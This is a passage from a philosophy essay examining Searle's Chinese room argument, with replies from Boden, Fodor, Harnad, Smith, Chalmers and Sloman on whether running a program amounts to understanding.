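The second premise is about how computational psychologists, who explain the mind as a system that processes information, use words like "see" and "understand". Boden writes, in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that computational psychology "does not credit the brain with seeing bean-sprouts or understanding English". *Boden's Reply*, a set of course notes from Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, makes the same point about the eye. The person sees a red apple, while the eye only passes on information about wavelengths of light.

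Boden accuses Searle of a category mistake, which is the error of treating something as a kind of thing it is not. Gilbert Ryle, the philosopher who made the term famous, imagined a visitor to Oxford who sees the colleges, libraries and laboratories and then asks where the university is. The visitor thinks the university is another building, when it is the way the things he has seen are organised. According to Boden, Searle makes a similar mistake when he describes the robot's stand-in brain as understanding English, because he treats the brain as the bearer of intelligence instead of its causal basis.

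Boden's second objection is that Searle puts a man who already understands English inside the skull. The computational psychologists Searle is attacking try to explain how a person understands things in terms of parts that don't understand them. No computational psychologist believes that the skull contains anything like that man.

They do believe in parts that carry out simple tasks, such as detecting edges. Suppose a row of brightness readings across the rim of the wok goes 9, 9, 9, 2, 2, 2. The differences between neighbouring readings are 0, 0, 7, 0 and 0, and the 7 marks the edge between the bright metal and the dark counter. A cell or circuit can do the equivalent of this subtraction without any idea of what a wok is. Other parts combine many such results into outlines, and the outlines into shapes, and after a very long series of such steps a person sees a wok.

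A critic might ask why a whole brain can't see, if one of its cells can detect an edge. Boden could answer that "detect" here means only that the cell responds to a change in brightness. Someone who sees bean sprouts can usually also name them, decide that they look a bit old, and leave them on the counter, all of which are things that a person does, rather than a brain.

The robot and the man inside it certainly seem to be different parties. The robot's remarks would not be Searle's, just as the room's opinion of Mao was not his. If the robot went on a rampage in Tokyo and killed people while Searle followed his rules in complete ignorance, nobody would convict him of homicide. But it doesn't follow that the robot is guilty, or even that it is an agent, since a lorry with failed brakes can also kill people without being an agent.

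### Whether a person is a brain

According to notes from Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, Searle's answer presupposes the controversial claim that the brain is the person. But denying that claim is also controversial. Many people think that if surgeons moved a woman's brain into another body, she would go with it, and one explanation would be that she is her brain. If she is her brain and she understands English, then her brain understands English, and Boden's second premise is false. Searle would be happy with this conclusion, since he sees nothing odd in saying that his brain understands English.

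Boden can make the objection without assuming anything about what human persons are, though. The robot and its computer are plainly two things, since the robot has an arm and the computer doesn't. Supporters of the robot reply claim that the robot would understand Chinese. As with the systems reply, the whole may understand Chinese even if a part doesn't, so the man's ignorance doesn't refute this claim.

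It does turn the objection into a version of the systems reply with a bigger system, and Searle answers the systems reply by memorising everything. But that answer works less well here, because he can't memorise a camera or an arm as he can a rule-book. If he leaves them outside, the robot is not a part of him, and he can't argue that it understands nothing on the grounds that everything in it is also in him. If he does the camera's job himself by looking at the counter, he will see the bean sprouts, and he may soon work out what 豆芽 means. Similarly, Crane thinks that if Searle had memorised the rules and started acting among Chinese people, he would before long have realised what the symbols meant.

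Boden's complaint about the man's English doesn't depend on the disputed premise either. Even someone who thinks whole brains understand English can agree that no *part* of a brain reads instructions in English and decides to obey them.

### Many simple parts instead of one man

Searle could try to answer that complaint by having thousands of clerks run the robot instead of one man. Each clerk would only do something simple, such as subtracting one brightness reading from another.

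The philosopher Lawrence Davis described something like this at MIT in 1974, according to Dennett. Davis imagined a giant robot in which telephone lines and offices full of people did the work of nerve fibres and brain structures. If a functionalist theory of pain were true, and the offices did everything the theory required, the robot would be in real pain, while the staff might feel none. This is hard to believe, and critics have used similar cases to argue that functionalism must be wrong.

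But Searle loses the man's report when he replaces him with thousands of clerks. That report mattered because the man did all of the computer's work himself and still understood nothing. A clerk who has subtracted 2 from 9 can't report on the whole system, and if switches replace the clerks, nobody can report anything. Searle is left with only the intuition that a lot of mindless parts can't add up to a mind.

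Leibniz relied on a similar intuition in the *Monadology*. He imagined a machine that could think and perceive, enlarged until a visitor could walk into it like a mill. The visitor would find only parts pushing one another, and nothing to explain a perception. Leibniz concluded that perception must belong to a simple substance, not a machine. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a visitor to an enlarged brain would find only cells releasing chemicals onto one another. Searle believes that brains are machines that produce understanding, so he can't rely on Leibniz's intuition about the mill.

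Searle still has his principle that form is not enough for content. If the principle is true, it doesn't matter how many people follow the rules or how little each of them knows. But his evidence for it came from what one man could report about himself. Boden attacks the principle directly in her English reply.

### The wrong kind of causal link

Fodor was one of the main architects of the computational theory of mind, but in his 1980 comment on Searle's paper he conceded that running the same program as a brain is not enough to give something that brain's beliefs. He still thought Searle was wrong about the robot. In his view, a computer might have beliefs about the world if it had the right causal connections to it, and a connection that runs through a man in the robot's head is not the right kind.

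An invented case about sight illustrates Fodor's objection to Searle. A technician watches a tree while a blindfolded patient lies in the next room. Whenever a leaf falls, the technician presses a button that stimulates the patient's brain and gives her the experience of a falling leaf. The tree causes her experiences, but most people would hesitate to say that she sees it. It would be silly to conclude from this that nobody ever sees a tree, or that light and eyes are no better than the technician. Fodor thinks Searle reasons this way when he infers from the failure of one odd causal connection that no causal connection would be enough.

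Fodor admitted that nobody knew what the right connections were, so it is difficult to say what is wrong with the man as a link. He passes on the same signals as the computer would, in the same order, and it isn't clear why a chip should be more acceptable.

In a 1991 piece, Fodor tried a different approach. He proposed that a system runs a program only if each symbol is the immediate cause of its effect, with nobody in between. On this definition, Searle in the room doesn't run the program. Searle called this perhaps the most desperate of the "zillions" of criticisms he had received, because Fodor was claiming that a man who sets out to follow the steps of a program thereby fails to follow them.

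Searle seems to have the stronger argument in this exchange. People have run programs by hand at least since Turing's paper machine, and Fodor needs a reason to exclude them other than that they cause trouble for his theory. Fodor's 1980 point about the inference still holds. Boden's objection has the advantage of not requiring the man to be a bad link. Even if he passes on the signals perfectly, his own understanding is irrelevant to the robot's.

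### Meaning and causal connection

When Fodor and Boden wrote, many philosophers had come to think that words get their meaning partly from causal connections with things. On a simple version of this theory, a cook's word "bean sprouts" refers to bean sprouts because bean sprouts, not turnips, regularly cause her to use it, or caused the people she learned it from to use it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the robot reply as taking the same approach.

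Hilary Putnam's 1981 example of a brain in a vat shows how much, on this view, depends on things outside the head. The brain has never had a body, and a computer feeds it signals that simulate a world. The brain may produce strings that look like English sentences, including "I am a brain in a vat". But according to Putnam, its words "brain" and "vat" don't refer to brains or vats, because it has never had the right sort of contact with either.

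If that is correct, the symbols in the original room may well be meaningless to anything inside it, because the room has no contact with hamburgers. The robot cook, however, satisfies at least the simple version of the theory, because bean sprouts regularly cause it to store the symbol 豆芽, and it uses that symbol to find and cook them.

Searle rejected this approach. In his replies to the commentators, he supposed that the symbol for egg foo yung in the Chinese room was causally connected to egg foo yung. The man would have no way of knowing this, so the symbol would still mean nothing to him. Searle also pointed out that someone can have the same visual experience whether she sees a tree or hallucinates one. She is only seeing if the tree is there, but what happens in her brain is enough to make the experience one of a tree. He thought that a brain in a vat could have all the mental states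 he had, though most of them would be false.

The hallucination is a serious difficulty for anyone who thinks that meaning depends only on present causes. The egg foo yung example is less persuasive. It shows that the man doesn't know what the symbol is connected to, but supporters of the robot reply were making a claim about the robot, not about him. Searle again treats the man's point of view as the only one that counts, which is what Boden objects to.

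Causal theories of meaning have trouble explaining mistakes. Suppose the robot's camera can't always tell bean sprouts from rice noodles, so the robot sometimes stores 豆芽 when it is looking at noodles. We would like to call this a mistake. But if a symbol simply means whatever causes it, then 豆芽 means "bean sprouts or noodles", and the robot was right. A theory of meaning needs a way to distinguish the causes that fix a symbol's meaning from those that only trigger errors. Fodor wrote extensively in the 1980s and 1990s about what sort of connection between a brain state and the world would make the state represent something.

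If the robot throws the noodles in, checks the pan, finds the wrong texture and starts again, we have some reason to say that it was looking for bean sprouts all along. In a passage reproduced by Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, John Haugeland suggests that original intentionality may depend on this kind of active engagement. Sentences have only derived intentionality, usually explained by the fact that people made them. Haugeland's alternative explanation is that sentences don't *do* anything with what they mean. They don't pursue goals, draw conclusions or care whether they are right. People do all of this, and perhaps a robot could too, even though somebody built it. Haugeland's suggestion seems to require that the robot both check the pan and care about the result, and the caring is harder to imagine.

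### Grounding the symbols

Stevan Harnad edited the journal that published Searle's paper, as he recalls in *Minds, Machines and Searle 2*. He defends Searle against the systems reply but disagrees with him about robots. He thinks symbols have to be grounded, meaning that a system must be able to connect them with things through its senses and movements, and not only with other symbols. A dictionary that defines bean sprouts as the shoots of a germinated bean doesn't help someone who doesn't know what a shoot, a bean or germination is. Looking those words up doesn't help either if their definitions lead only to more words.

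This is why Harnad doubts that the room as Searle describes it could work. In 1989 he questioned whether a machine could pass the Turing test, in any language, without operations that draw on sensory and motor abilities. If he is right, Searle was wrong to assume that a program could handle conversation in isolation from everything else people can do.

Harnad's view also explains why Searle's argument is harder to apply to a robot than to a program. In Harnad's example of a thermostat, a computer could decide when to turn the heating on, but it couldn't replace the thermometer or the furnace, because something has to respond to the actual temperature and something has to heat the house. A robot's sensing and moving are also physical processes. Searle can do all the robot's computing himself and report that he understands nothing, but he can't do the camera's work by manipulating symbols.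 Harnad therefore held that a model with non-symbolic parts is immune to the Chinese room argument.

This shows only that Searle's way of testing for understanding no longer applies to such a robot, not that the robot would understand. It also does little to help the original supporters of strong AI. Harnad thinks that the need for grounding counts against purely symbolic theories of mind such as Fodor's, and it would presumably count against Schank's too.

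Other researchers have tried to build on the idea in developmental robotics, where a robot might learn an object's name by hearing it while seeing the object from several angles, much as a child does. Tom Ziemke argued in 2016 that a camera and limbs may not be enough, and that a robot with layers of bodily regulation might ground emotion as well as meaning. Such a robot would be closer to a living cook, who wants to eat the bean sprouts because she is hungry.

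Harnad came to doubt that grounding was enough. In 1989 he thought it highly unlikely that anyone could build a robot that said and did everything we do but felt nothing, and he regarded the possibility as untestable anyway. By 2012, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued that even a robot whose symbols were grounded in the world would lack feeling, such as the feeling of understanding. The robot cook might nevertheless know what bean sprouts are while feeling nothing, unless understanding has to feel like something.

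## The English reply: what running a program involves

In her English reply, Boden claims that running a program always involves some understanding, at least of the rule-book, whether a man or a machine runs it. She starts from the fact that the man in the robot's head can make its hand grasp the bean sprouts only because he can read his rule-book. If the rules were written in Finnish, which he can't read, he couldn't follow them, and the bean sprouts would stay on the counter.

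### Two languages in the room

The man in the Chinese room only matches the Chinese symbols, but he reads and follows the English ones. Searle, imagining himself as the man, writes that for the purposes of the Chinese he is an instantiation of the program, and he judges the computer by his own ignorance of Chinese. But a computer also handles two sorts of symbols. The stories and questions are its data, and its program consists of instructions in a programming language. Boden thinks the computer's relation to those instructions is like the man's relation to English, not Chinese.

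She explains the difference in a passage reproduced in Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Problem Set 04*. People can deal with a language they don't know only as something to look at, or as a set of forms related to one another, but they find it very difficult to ignore what familiar words in their own language mean. For example, most people hesitate when they try to name the ink colour of the word "red" printed in blue, because they can't help reading the word.

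Boden mentions an exception, Douglas Hofstadter's pq-system. Its strings consist of dashes, p's and q's, as in `--p---q-----`. The rules for producing new strings use only these marks, but many readers soon see this example as "two plus three equals five". People can therefore think of an interpretation of a formal system without anyone suggesting it. Nothing like this happens to Searle's man, presumably because Chinese is much harder to guess than addition.

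The man's behaviour shows that he understands English, so Searle doesn't need to tell us. But it shows only that he understands a small part of the language. According to Boden, he could have forgotten 99 per cent of Searle's vocabulary and still do his job. He doesn't need "restaurant" or "chlorophyll", though he may need "find", "compare", "two", "triangular" and "window", and he could understand even these less fully than Searle does. He has to understand conditional sentences to follow a rule about what to hand out if he sees a squoggle. Very likely he also needs a way to express negation and the order of events and, if his rules parse the Chinese sentences, words for grammatical categories.

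Boden concludes that the man needs only as much English as is equivalent to the programming language "understood by a computer" that gives the same answers. Her whole argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The man runs the program by following the rule-book.
2. He can follow the rule-book only because he understands the English in it.
3. A computer that runs the program stands to its programming language as the man stands to this English.
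4. The symbols in a program make the machine do things, so they have consequences and are not just shapes.
5. These consequences give the symbols a minimal sort of meaning for the machine.
6. So running a program involves a minimal sort of understanding, and programs are not purely formal.

It is hard to deny that the man understands his instructions. Most of the dispute is about whether he can fairly be compared to the computer, and Boden supports the comparison with an account of what instructions do.

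### What an instruction does

Suppose a machine has two instructions. `SET A 2` stores the numeral 2 in a part of memory labelled A, and `IF A > 1 RING` sounds a bell if the number stored there is greater than 1. A restaurant uses the machine to track hamburgers that are ready to leave the kitchen, and the bell calls the waitress.

The "2" stands for two hamburgers, which are its denotation. It also has procedural consequences, meaning effects on what the machine does. Once the machine has carried out SET A 2, it will ring the bell at the next step, which it wouldn't have done if the numeral had been 1. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Boden holds that the procedural consequences of any program give it "a toehold in semantics", and that this semantics is causal, not denotational.

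Suppose a hospital buys the machine and uses it to count patients in the waiting room. The instructions, numerals and bell are the same, and the machine handles the "2" as it did in the restaurant. The symbol's procedural consequences therefore can't determine whether it is about patients or hamburgers. Boden doesn't claim that her causal semantics can determine this.

The computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith had already drawn a similar distinction in *Linguistic and Computational Semantics* (1982). In his terms, a symbol's declarative import is what it stands for, and its procedural consequence is what it leads a processor to do. One of his examples is an expression in LISP, a programming language then widely used in AI research, that tells the machine to store 2 under the name A and then add A to 1. The expression's declarative import is the number three, and its procedural consequence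 is that the machine returns the numeral "3" and A now holds 2.

A person who knew only that the expression stood for three would miss the change to A, which might affect everything the machine did afterwards. Someone who knew only the procedural consequence could predict which marks the machine would produce, but wouldn't know that the marks had anything to do with numbers.

Smith partly supports Boden, since he insists that an account of a program is incomplete if it leaves out what the program makes the machine do. But he finds it "a little far-fetched" to call these effects semantic, and he denies that describing them can replace an account of what the symbols stand for. He also notes that a LISP programmer can set x to 3, or ask whether x is 3, but can't *state* that x is 3, so even if a machine understands LISP, nobody can tell it anything in that language.

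Smith also observes that in a program that deals with finance, the data stand for people and their money, but the terms in the program stand for the data. The English in the Chinese room works the same way. In the toy rule-book, "card" refers to a card, and only the Chinese on the card has anything to do with hamburgers. The man could therefore understand every rule perfectly and still know only about cards and slips. Whatever understanding a machine may have of its program would presumably have the same limit.

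### From a toehold to Chinese

The English reply therefore claims fairly little by itself. Course notes from Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi describe it as finding a minimal kind of intentionality in the room, not an understanding of Chinese. It doesn't imply that Schank's programs understood the stories they answered questions about. Searle could accept the whole argument and still reject strong AI, because proponents of strong AI promised a computer that understood Chinese, and a man can understand English without understanding Chinese.

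Boden suggests that the same idea might apply to natural languages. Many computational psychologists think that words and sentences are like small programs, which start various kinds of mental activity in anyone who understands them. On this view, learning a language means setting up the right causal connections. Some link words with the world, such as "cat" with the thing on the mat. Others link words with the procedures that interpret them, which speakers can't observe in themselves.

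The English word "hamburger" may make a reader picture a bun, expect somebody to eat it, and remember what burnt meat tastes like. In the toy room, the symbol 焦 ("burnt") only makes the man put a card on the desk. In a better program, each Chinese symbol would have many procedural consequences of its own, instead of being a passive object that the instructions move around. The symbol for a hamburger might lead the program to the symbols for food, eating and paying, and from there to whatever it had stored about customers who storm out.

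Some philosophers think that connections of this sort are enough for meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a computer state that represents a kiwi because it is linked to the states for "bird" and "flightless", and perhaps to images of typical kiwis. A machine with one counter and a bell can easily be put to a second use, but it would be much harder to find a second subject that fitted thousands of connected symbols for birds.

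Even so, the connections would all run from one symbol to another, so it isn't clear what would make the symbols about birds instead of something else with the same structure. Boden can also appeal to the robot, whose symbols are causally connected to things outside it. But then a program's procedural consequences only partly explain how its symbols could refer to hamburgers, and the causal connections through the robot's camera and arm have to explain the rest.

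### Whether a processor understands its instructions

The obvious objection to the English reply is that an instruction can make a machine do something without the machine understanding it. A player piano runs on a perforated paper roll. When a certain hole comes round, air passes through it and a hammer strikes a G. The hole has a consequence, and the person who punched it intended it as an instruction, but nobody thinks the piano understands the roll.

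A machine could also replace the man in the toy room. An engineer might cut the shape 焦 out of a metal plate and add levers, so that whenever a slip with a raised 焦 fitted into the hole, the right card would drop onto the desk. Similar levers could handle the other two rules. The device would run the same program as the man without using English. The man needs English only because somebody has to tell him what to do. His understanding of the rule-book therefore looks like an accident of Searle's example rather than part of running a program.

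The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a real computer in similar terms. Millions of transistors change state, and a sequence of voltages causes the machine to perform an operation. Nothing inside it literally reads the data or recognises that a string of symbols has a certain form. Sometimes the characters a programmer types are just switches that turn a dot on the screen red or make a car change gear.

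This seriously weakens the part of the argument that relies on the man. Even if he understands his instructions, it doesn't follow that everything that runs a program understands its own. Boden also objects elsewhere that Searle has put a man who understands English where psychologists believe there are only simple parts, so she can hardly treat his English as typical of what those parts can do. Her best defence is that a processor needs the equivalent of only a very small part of his English.

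Boden can still use the argument from procedural consequences, which doesn't depend on the man. She could say that the levers, once somebody has set them up to respond to a shape in a particular way, have the beginnings of what the man has when he understands "copy". If learning a language means setting up causal connections, then his understanding of the word also consists of such connections, though he has many more of them. For example, he can copy with a pencil or a brush, explain to a child what copying is, and see that he has copied something badly.

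The disagreement is therefore about what understanding consists of. If it builds up gradually from causal connections, as Boden's account of language suggests, the levers have a little of what it takes, though hardly enough to deserve the name. If it is something beyond those connections, the levers have none, and a machine with a billion times as many would have none either. Searle thinks the computer understands no Chinese, and he would no doubt say that it doesn't understand its program at all either. The player piano example doesn't settle the matter, because Boden could agree that the piano has almost no understanding and still say that a complex program has more. But if a player piano has almost as much of a toehold in semantics as a simple program does, the program's toehold is very small.

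In 2002 John Haugeland argued that a processor must in some sense understand the commands in its program, because it carries them out as their specifications require. He said we can make sense of a computer as executing a program only if we see its processor as "responding to the program prescriptions as meaningful".

Suppose a processor receives the instruction ADD 2 3 and returns 6. An engineer will say that it has made a mistake. But the voltages inside it obeyed the laws of physics, so nothing went wrong physically. To call the result a mistake, the engineer has to treat ADD as specifying what the processor ought to do. Nobody would say that a stone rolling down a hill had made a mistake, because it has no instructions to follow.

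However, a player piano can also play a wrong note, and the note is wrong because the person who made the roll wanted a different one. The processor's mistake may likewise be a mistake only by the engineers' standards. In that case, the instruction has derived intentionality, like a sentence in the manual, and the processor doesn't need to understand it. Haugeland's claim is about how people make sense of computers, so it allows this interpretation. He also didn't conclude that a processor had much of a mind. He thought genuine intelligence required the ability to commit oneself in how one lives, which the Stanford Encyclopedia sums up as love.

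Fodor's 1991 definition of running a program excludes anyone who reads a rule and decides to obey it, so the man in the room would not count as running one. Fodor inferred that Searle's set-up was irrelevant to whether a machine that did the same processing as a Chinese speaker's brain would thereby speak Chinese. The set-up would be just as irrelevant to Boden's claim, because she, like Searle, treats the man as an example of something that runs a program.

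Searle objected that Fodor had given no argument for excluding the man. But Fodor's definition does fit a processor, where one voltage leads to the next and nobody reads anything. Even if the man and the processor both run the program, only the man does so by understanding sentences.

### From syntax to semantics

Boden's conclusion that programs aren't purely formal would matter even if nobody had ever thought of the Chinese room, because Searle relies on the opposite claim in his more general argument of 1984:

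1. Programs are purely formal, or syntactic.
2. Human minds have mental contents, or semantics.
3. Syntax by itself is neither the same thing as semantics nor sufficient for it.
4. So programs by themselves are neither the same thing as minds nor sufficient for them.

Few of Searle's critics deny that minds have contents, but some reject his claim that syntax is insufficient for semantics. The computer scientist William Rapaport has long defended "syntactic semantics", in which a system understands a Chinese word by linking it to a concept it also represents syntactically. Harnad's dictionary, in which every definition leads only to more words, is an obvious difficulty for this view.

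The premise is easy to believe when applied to the systems that logicians study. A logician lists the basic symbols and the rules for combining them, and supplies their meanings separately. Hofstadter's string `--p---q-----`, for instance, can mean "two plus three equals five". But if p means "equals" and q means "taken from", it means that two equals three taken from five. Both readings are true and fit every string that the rules produce, so in this case at least, the syntax doesn't determine the semantics.

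A running program does things, however, unlike the marks in a logic book. Searle seems to use "program" for both the written text and the running process. If he means the written text, it may well be purely formal, but then he has shown only that a piece of writing isn't a mind and can't produce one by itself, which nobody disputes. If he means the running process, his conclusion contradicts strong AI, but Boden denies his first premise. Melnyk makes a related criticism in *Searle's Abstract Argument Against Strong AI*, arguing that Searle needs one particular account of what a program is and gives no good reason to prefer it to another account on which the argument fails.

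Dennett (1987), in *Fast Thinking*, points out that a program lying on a shelf can't even add 2 and 2. He suspects that some people find Searle's conclusion obvious because they confuse it with this trivial truth, though he doesn't accuse Searle of the confusion. He takes Searle to mean that if an object can't produce a mind, no one can make it do so by programming it. Dennett describes programming as changing how an object's states depend on one another and, unlike Searle, thinks this kind of reorganisation is precisely what could give something a mind.

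David Chalmers made the same point in 1996 with a parody:

1. Recipes are syntactic.
2. Syntax is not sufficient for crumbliness.
3. Cakes are crumbly.
4. So implementing a recipe is not sufficient for making a cake.

A recipe is only words, but a cook who follows it ends up with a crumbly cake, because the recipe determines what happens to real flour and butter. Chalmers thinks that a program can similarly determine what happens in a physical machine, so we can infer little about what the machine can do from the fact that a written program is only a set of symbols.

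Searle has a good answer to this. A cook who followed a cake recipe's steps with sand and glue instead of the listed ingredients wouldn't get a cake. A program, unlike a recipe, doesn't specify materials. In 2010 Searle emphasised that whether two systems run the same program doesn't depend on their physical makeup. If one of them understands Chinese because of what it is made of, the program doesn't explain that understanding. On this view, understanding depends on a system's material, as a cake's crumbliness depends on its ingredients.

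But some results don't depend on the ingredients. A man or a machine with metal fingers could carry out a program that sorts index cards by surname. The cards would end up in alphabetical order either way, even if they were made of plastic. So the parody shows that implementing a program can have effects that no piece of writing has, and Searle's answer shows that some effects also require the right materials. Neither establishes whether understanding is more like crumbliness or alphabetical order, and nor does the premise that syntax is not sufficient for semantics.

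Even if the argument is sound, a good deal of AI is compatible with it. In *Searle's Chinese Box*, Hauser (1997) distinguishes "AI proper" from what he calls "Essential AI", the doctrine that thinking is the right kind of computing, so neither can occur without the other. If programs aren't sufficient for minds, Essential AI is false. But a computer might still think because of its program together with something else, such as its connections to the world.

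### The wall that runs WordStar

By 1990 Searle had decided that he had conceded too much to his opponents by assuming that a computer has a syntax and denying only that this could give it a semantics. *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, his presidential address to the American Philosophical Association, argues that a physical object has a syntax only when someone assigns it one. He says that this argument is separate from the Chinese room, and that he should have seen it ten years earlier.

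The physical states that people treat as 0s and 1s can be voltages, the positions of cogs, or the presence and absence of water in a pipe. Ned Block describes logic gates that use cats, mice and cheese, and Zenon Pylyshyn suggests that a group of trained pigeons could carry out a computation.

Defenders of the computational theory see nothing strange in this, since carburettors can also be made of different metals. Searle thinks the comparison fails because carburettors have to produce a certain physical effect, so nobody says that one could be made out of pigeons. On the textbook definition, a computer only needs states that someone can label with 0s and 1s, and anything can be labelled that way. Searle says that the wall behind him is running WordStar, an early word-processing program, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules has the same structure as the program. He adds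 that a big enough wall would be running every program, including any that the brain runs.

As a simplified case, suppose somebody takes two seconds to type "hi" in WordStar. The program goes through three states, which we can call "blank page", "page with h" and "page with hi". During the same two seconds, the molecules in the wall go through three different arrangements. If we give these arrangements the same three labels in order, then the wall has gone through the states of the program in the right order. With enough labels, we could do the same for somebody typing a novel.

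Chalmers, Block and Haugeland reply that the wall has gone through the right states without running the program. WordStar also determines what would have happened if the typist had pressed other keys. If she had typed "o" instead of "i", the screen would have shown "ho". The wall would have done exactly what it did, because nothing connects the keyboard to its molecules. To run a program, a system's states must cause one another in a way that would have produced the right result whatever the input had been. Haugeland adds that symbols must be things that a system can reliably write and read again. A computer can save "hi" and retrieve it the next day, which the wall cannot do.

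This seems to be a complete answer to the claim about the wall, and Searle partly accepts it. In the same address, he says that a tighter definition of computation could probably avoid the result that everything is a computer, and he mentions unpublished work by Smith and others that stresses causal relations between a program's states. But he thinks the deeper problem would remain, because a physical state is a computational state only if someone has assigned it a computational role, however elaborate the causal relations are.

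He is right that people choose the labels, and a different choice can make the same device count as a different logic gate. Suppose an electrical gate has two inputs and one output, each of which can be at 4 or 7 volts, and the output is at 7 volts only when both inputs are. If 7 volts counts as 1 and 4 volts as 0, the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, which engineers would call an AND gate. If 4 volts counts as 1 and 7 volts as 0, the output is 1 whenever at least one input is 1, which makes it an OR gate. The gate's physical properties don't determine which description to use.

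Smith's view of computation is surprisingly close to Searle's. Smith thinks a calculator, unlike a car, is a computer because people take the calculator's parts to stand for numbers and operations. He admits that this definition of computation relies on the mind and so will disappoint anyone who hoped to use computation to explain how the mind grasps meaning.

But changing the labels doesn't change how the gate works. The output will go to 7 volts in the same circumstances, and would still do so if everyone forgot which voltage was supposed to be 1. Searle infers that being a logical 1 depends on an observer because physics doesn't define it, and Georges Rey objects that this doesn't follow. Physics doesn't define "predator" either, but foxes eat rabbits whether or not anyone classifies them as predators.

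Boden's causal semantics depends only on what leads to what inside the machine, so it can still hold if the machine's states are relabelled. Searle's newer argument, that a machine has no syntax of its own, may be a bigger problem for his Chinese room argument than for Boden. If a machine has no syntax of its own, it is misleading to say that syntax is all it has. The machine itself has a very large number of physical states that cause one another. The Chinese room was never meant to show that causes can't produce understanding, since Searle thinks they produce it in brains.

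The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests on these grounds that AI researchers may not need to get semantics from syntax at all, and should look for it in causal connections. Its example is a toaster. If a light square of bread counts as 0 and a dark one as 1, a toaster rewrites 0s as 1s, but no philosopher worries about how it gets from syntax to toast. However, people agree much less about what would count as understanding than about what counts as toast.

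## What counts as understanding, and whether it must be conscious

People who disagree about whether a computer understands Chinese may mean different things by "understand". A waitress in Chengdu who takes an order for a 汉堡, a hamburger, understands the word in at least three ways:

- She can use it correctly in all sorts of situations. She writes it on the order, shouts it to the cook, and apologises if the hamburger comes out burnt. We can call this competence.
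- She has states that are about hamburgers, such as the belief that the restaurant has run out of them. This is intentionality.
- When a customer says the word, she is aware of what it means. We can call this conscious grasp.

Conscious grasp usually accompanies the beliefs and abilities involved in understanding, but each can occur without the other. While the waitress is asleep, she still believes that the restaurant has run out of hamburgers, though she isn't consciously grasping anything. A tourist who has learnt one sentence from a phrase book may know that he is asking for a hamburger, but not understand her when she asks whether he wants onions.

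The man in the Chinese room has some of the waitress's competence, as long as he has his rule-book and the questions come on paper. But if somebody handed him a real hamburger and asked him to label it, he wouldn't know which slip to choose. He has thoughts about hamburgers, since he also answers questions about them in English, but he doesn't connect any of these thoughts with 汉堡. He has no conscious grasp of the Chinese. The room as a whole has the same competence on paper as the man, and supporters and critics of the systems reply disagree about whether it has anything more.

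In a footnote to his 1980 paper, Searle says that understanding implies having intentional states and that those states are true or otherwise successful. He adds that his argument concerns only whether the computer has the states, so it is officially about intentionality. His evidence, however, is what the man in the room is aware of, and several of his critics think this is evidence about something other than intentionality.

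Separating the three notions also helps with an objection about speed. Dennett points out that something that can't work out what is happening around it quickly enough to fend for itself isn't practically intelligent, however complex it is. A man with a rule-book the size of a library might take years to turn down the onions. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tim Maudlin thinks that even extreme slowness violates no necessary condition on thinking. If we met aliens who thought a thousand times faster than we do, we wouldn't conclude that we had never understood our own languages. Dennett and Maudlin could both be right, because the room's symbols could still be about onions even if it were too slow to be competent in a restaurant.

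### Whether a computer understands a little

Searle's critics told him that understanding comes in degrees and kinds, and that whether someone understands is sometimes a matter for decision. Searle agrees, and says he understands French less well than English, and German less well still. But he says his argument needs only clear cases, and that his car and his adding machine clearly understand nothing. When people say that an automatic door "knows" when to open, he thinks they are speaking metaphorically, and that they do so because tools serve human purposes. He says the computer's understanding of Chinese is "zero", rather than partial like his own understanding of German.

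Searle insisted on the literal sense of "understand" because the AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had written in 1963 that the cognition they claimed for computers was exactly the same as that of human beings. If they had meant only that a computer understands stories in the way an automatic door "understands" instructions from its photoelectric cell, he wouldn't have thought the claim worth discussing.

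Still, clear cases of understanding and of its absence don't settle whether a room that talks like a native speaker understands. The adding machine is a clear case of absence partly because it does so little. Searle puts the room in the same class because both only manipulate symbols, but the dispute is about whether manipulating symbols could amount to understanding.

In her English reply, Boden credits programs with a very small amount of understanding because the symbols in them make things happen. Aaron Sloman, her colleague at Sussex, worked out a similar idea in more detail. Sloman (1985) argues in *What Enables a Machine to Understand?* that "understanding" stands for a cluster of abilities, and that different people, animals and machines may have different parts of it.

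Sloman begins with an ordinary computer that has the numeral 5 stored in memory location 12. When the computer carries out an instruction to add 1 to whatever is in location 12, the symbol "12" directs its activity to that location. Sloman holds that this is enough for the symbol to refer to the location, for the computer. His rough definition is that a symbol refers to an object for a user if it makes the user's activities relate to or involve that object.

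Sloman treats other kinds of meaning in the same way. A symbol refers to a number for a machine if the machine uses it as people use numerals when they count and add. He thinks this is close to what a young child knows about number words, which the child memorises as a sequence and recites in certain activities. If an expression makes a machine do something only when a certain condition holds, the expression means, for that machine, that the condition holds.

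The rest of his list includes drawing inferences, noticing and correcting mistakes in stored information, extending one's language when it proves inadequate, and using symbols to form goals. Even a computer without any AI program has several of these abilities, whereas a filing cabinet has none, although it may contain far more information.

But location 12 is inside the computer, while hamburgers are outside it. Sloman found it implausible that the story programs of his day could really think about parties or passionate murders, whatever they printed. He conjectured that reference to the outside world has to build on a simpler kind of reference, to things inside the computer.

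Sloman also thought that what people understand matters to them in a way that it doesn't to these programs, and that this difference has little to do with reference. A reader of Searle's story can see why the customer storms out, partly because she knows what it is like to be hungry and get something inedible. A machine without desires of its own might correctly infer that he didn't eat the hamburger but entirely miss why he stormed out. Sloman says that such a machine could understand well enough to be "an utterly slavish servant", but that nobody should ask it to mind children.

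Sloman concludes that it is pointless to ask which abilities are necessary for *real* understanding, because the ordinary word "understanding" isn't that precise. If someone objects that a machine with the whole cluster of abilities would still lack something, he challenges them to describe precisely what is missing.

Searle could accept this challenge, agree that most items on the list are optional, and say that a machine might have all of them without being conscious. Sloman can't answer this just by saying that the word is vague, because a vague word can still have a necessary condition. For example, there is no exact limit on how much hair a bald man can have, but he must have a head. But Searle needs an argument that consciousness is a necessary condition.

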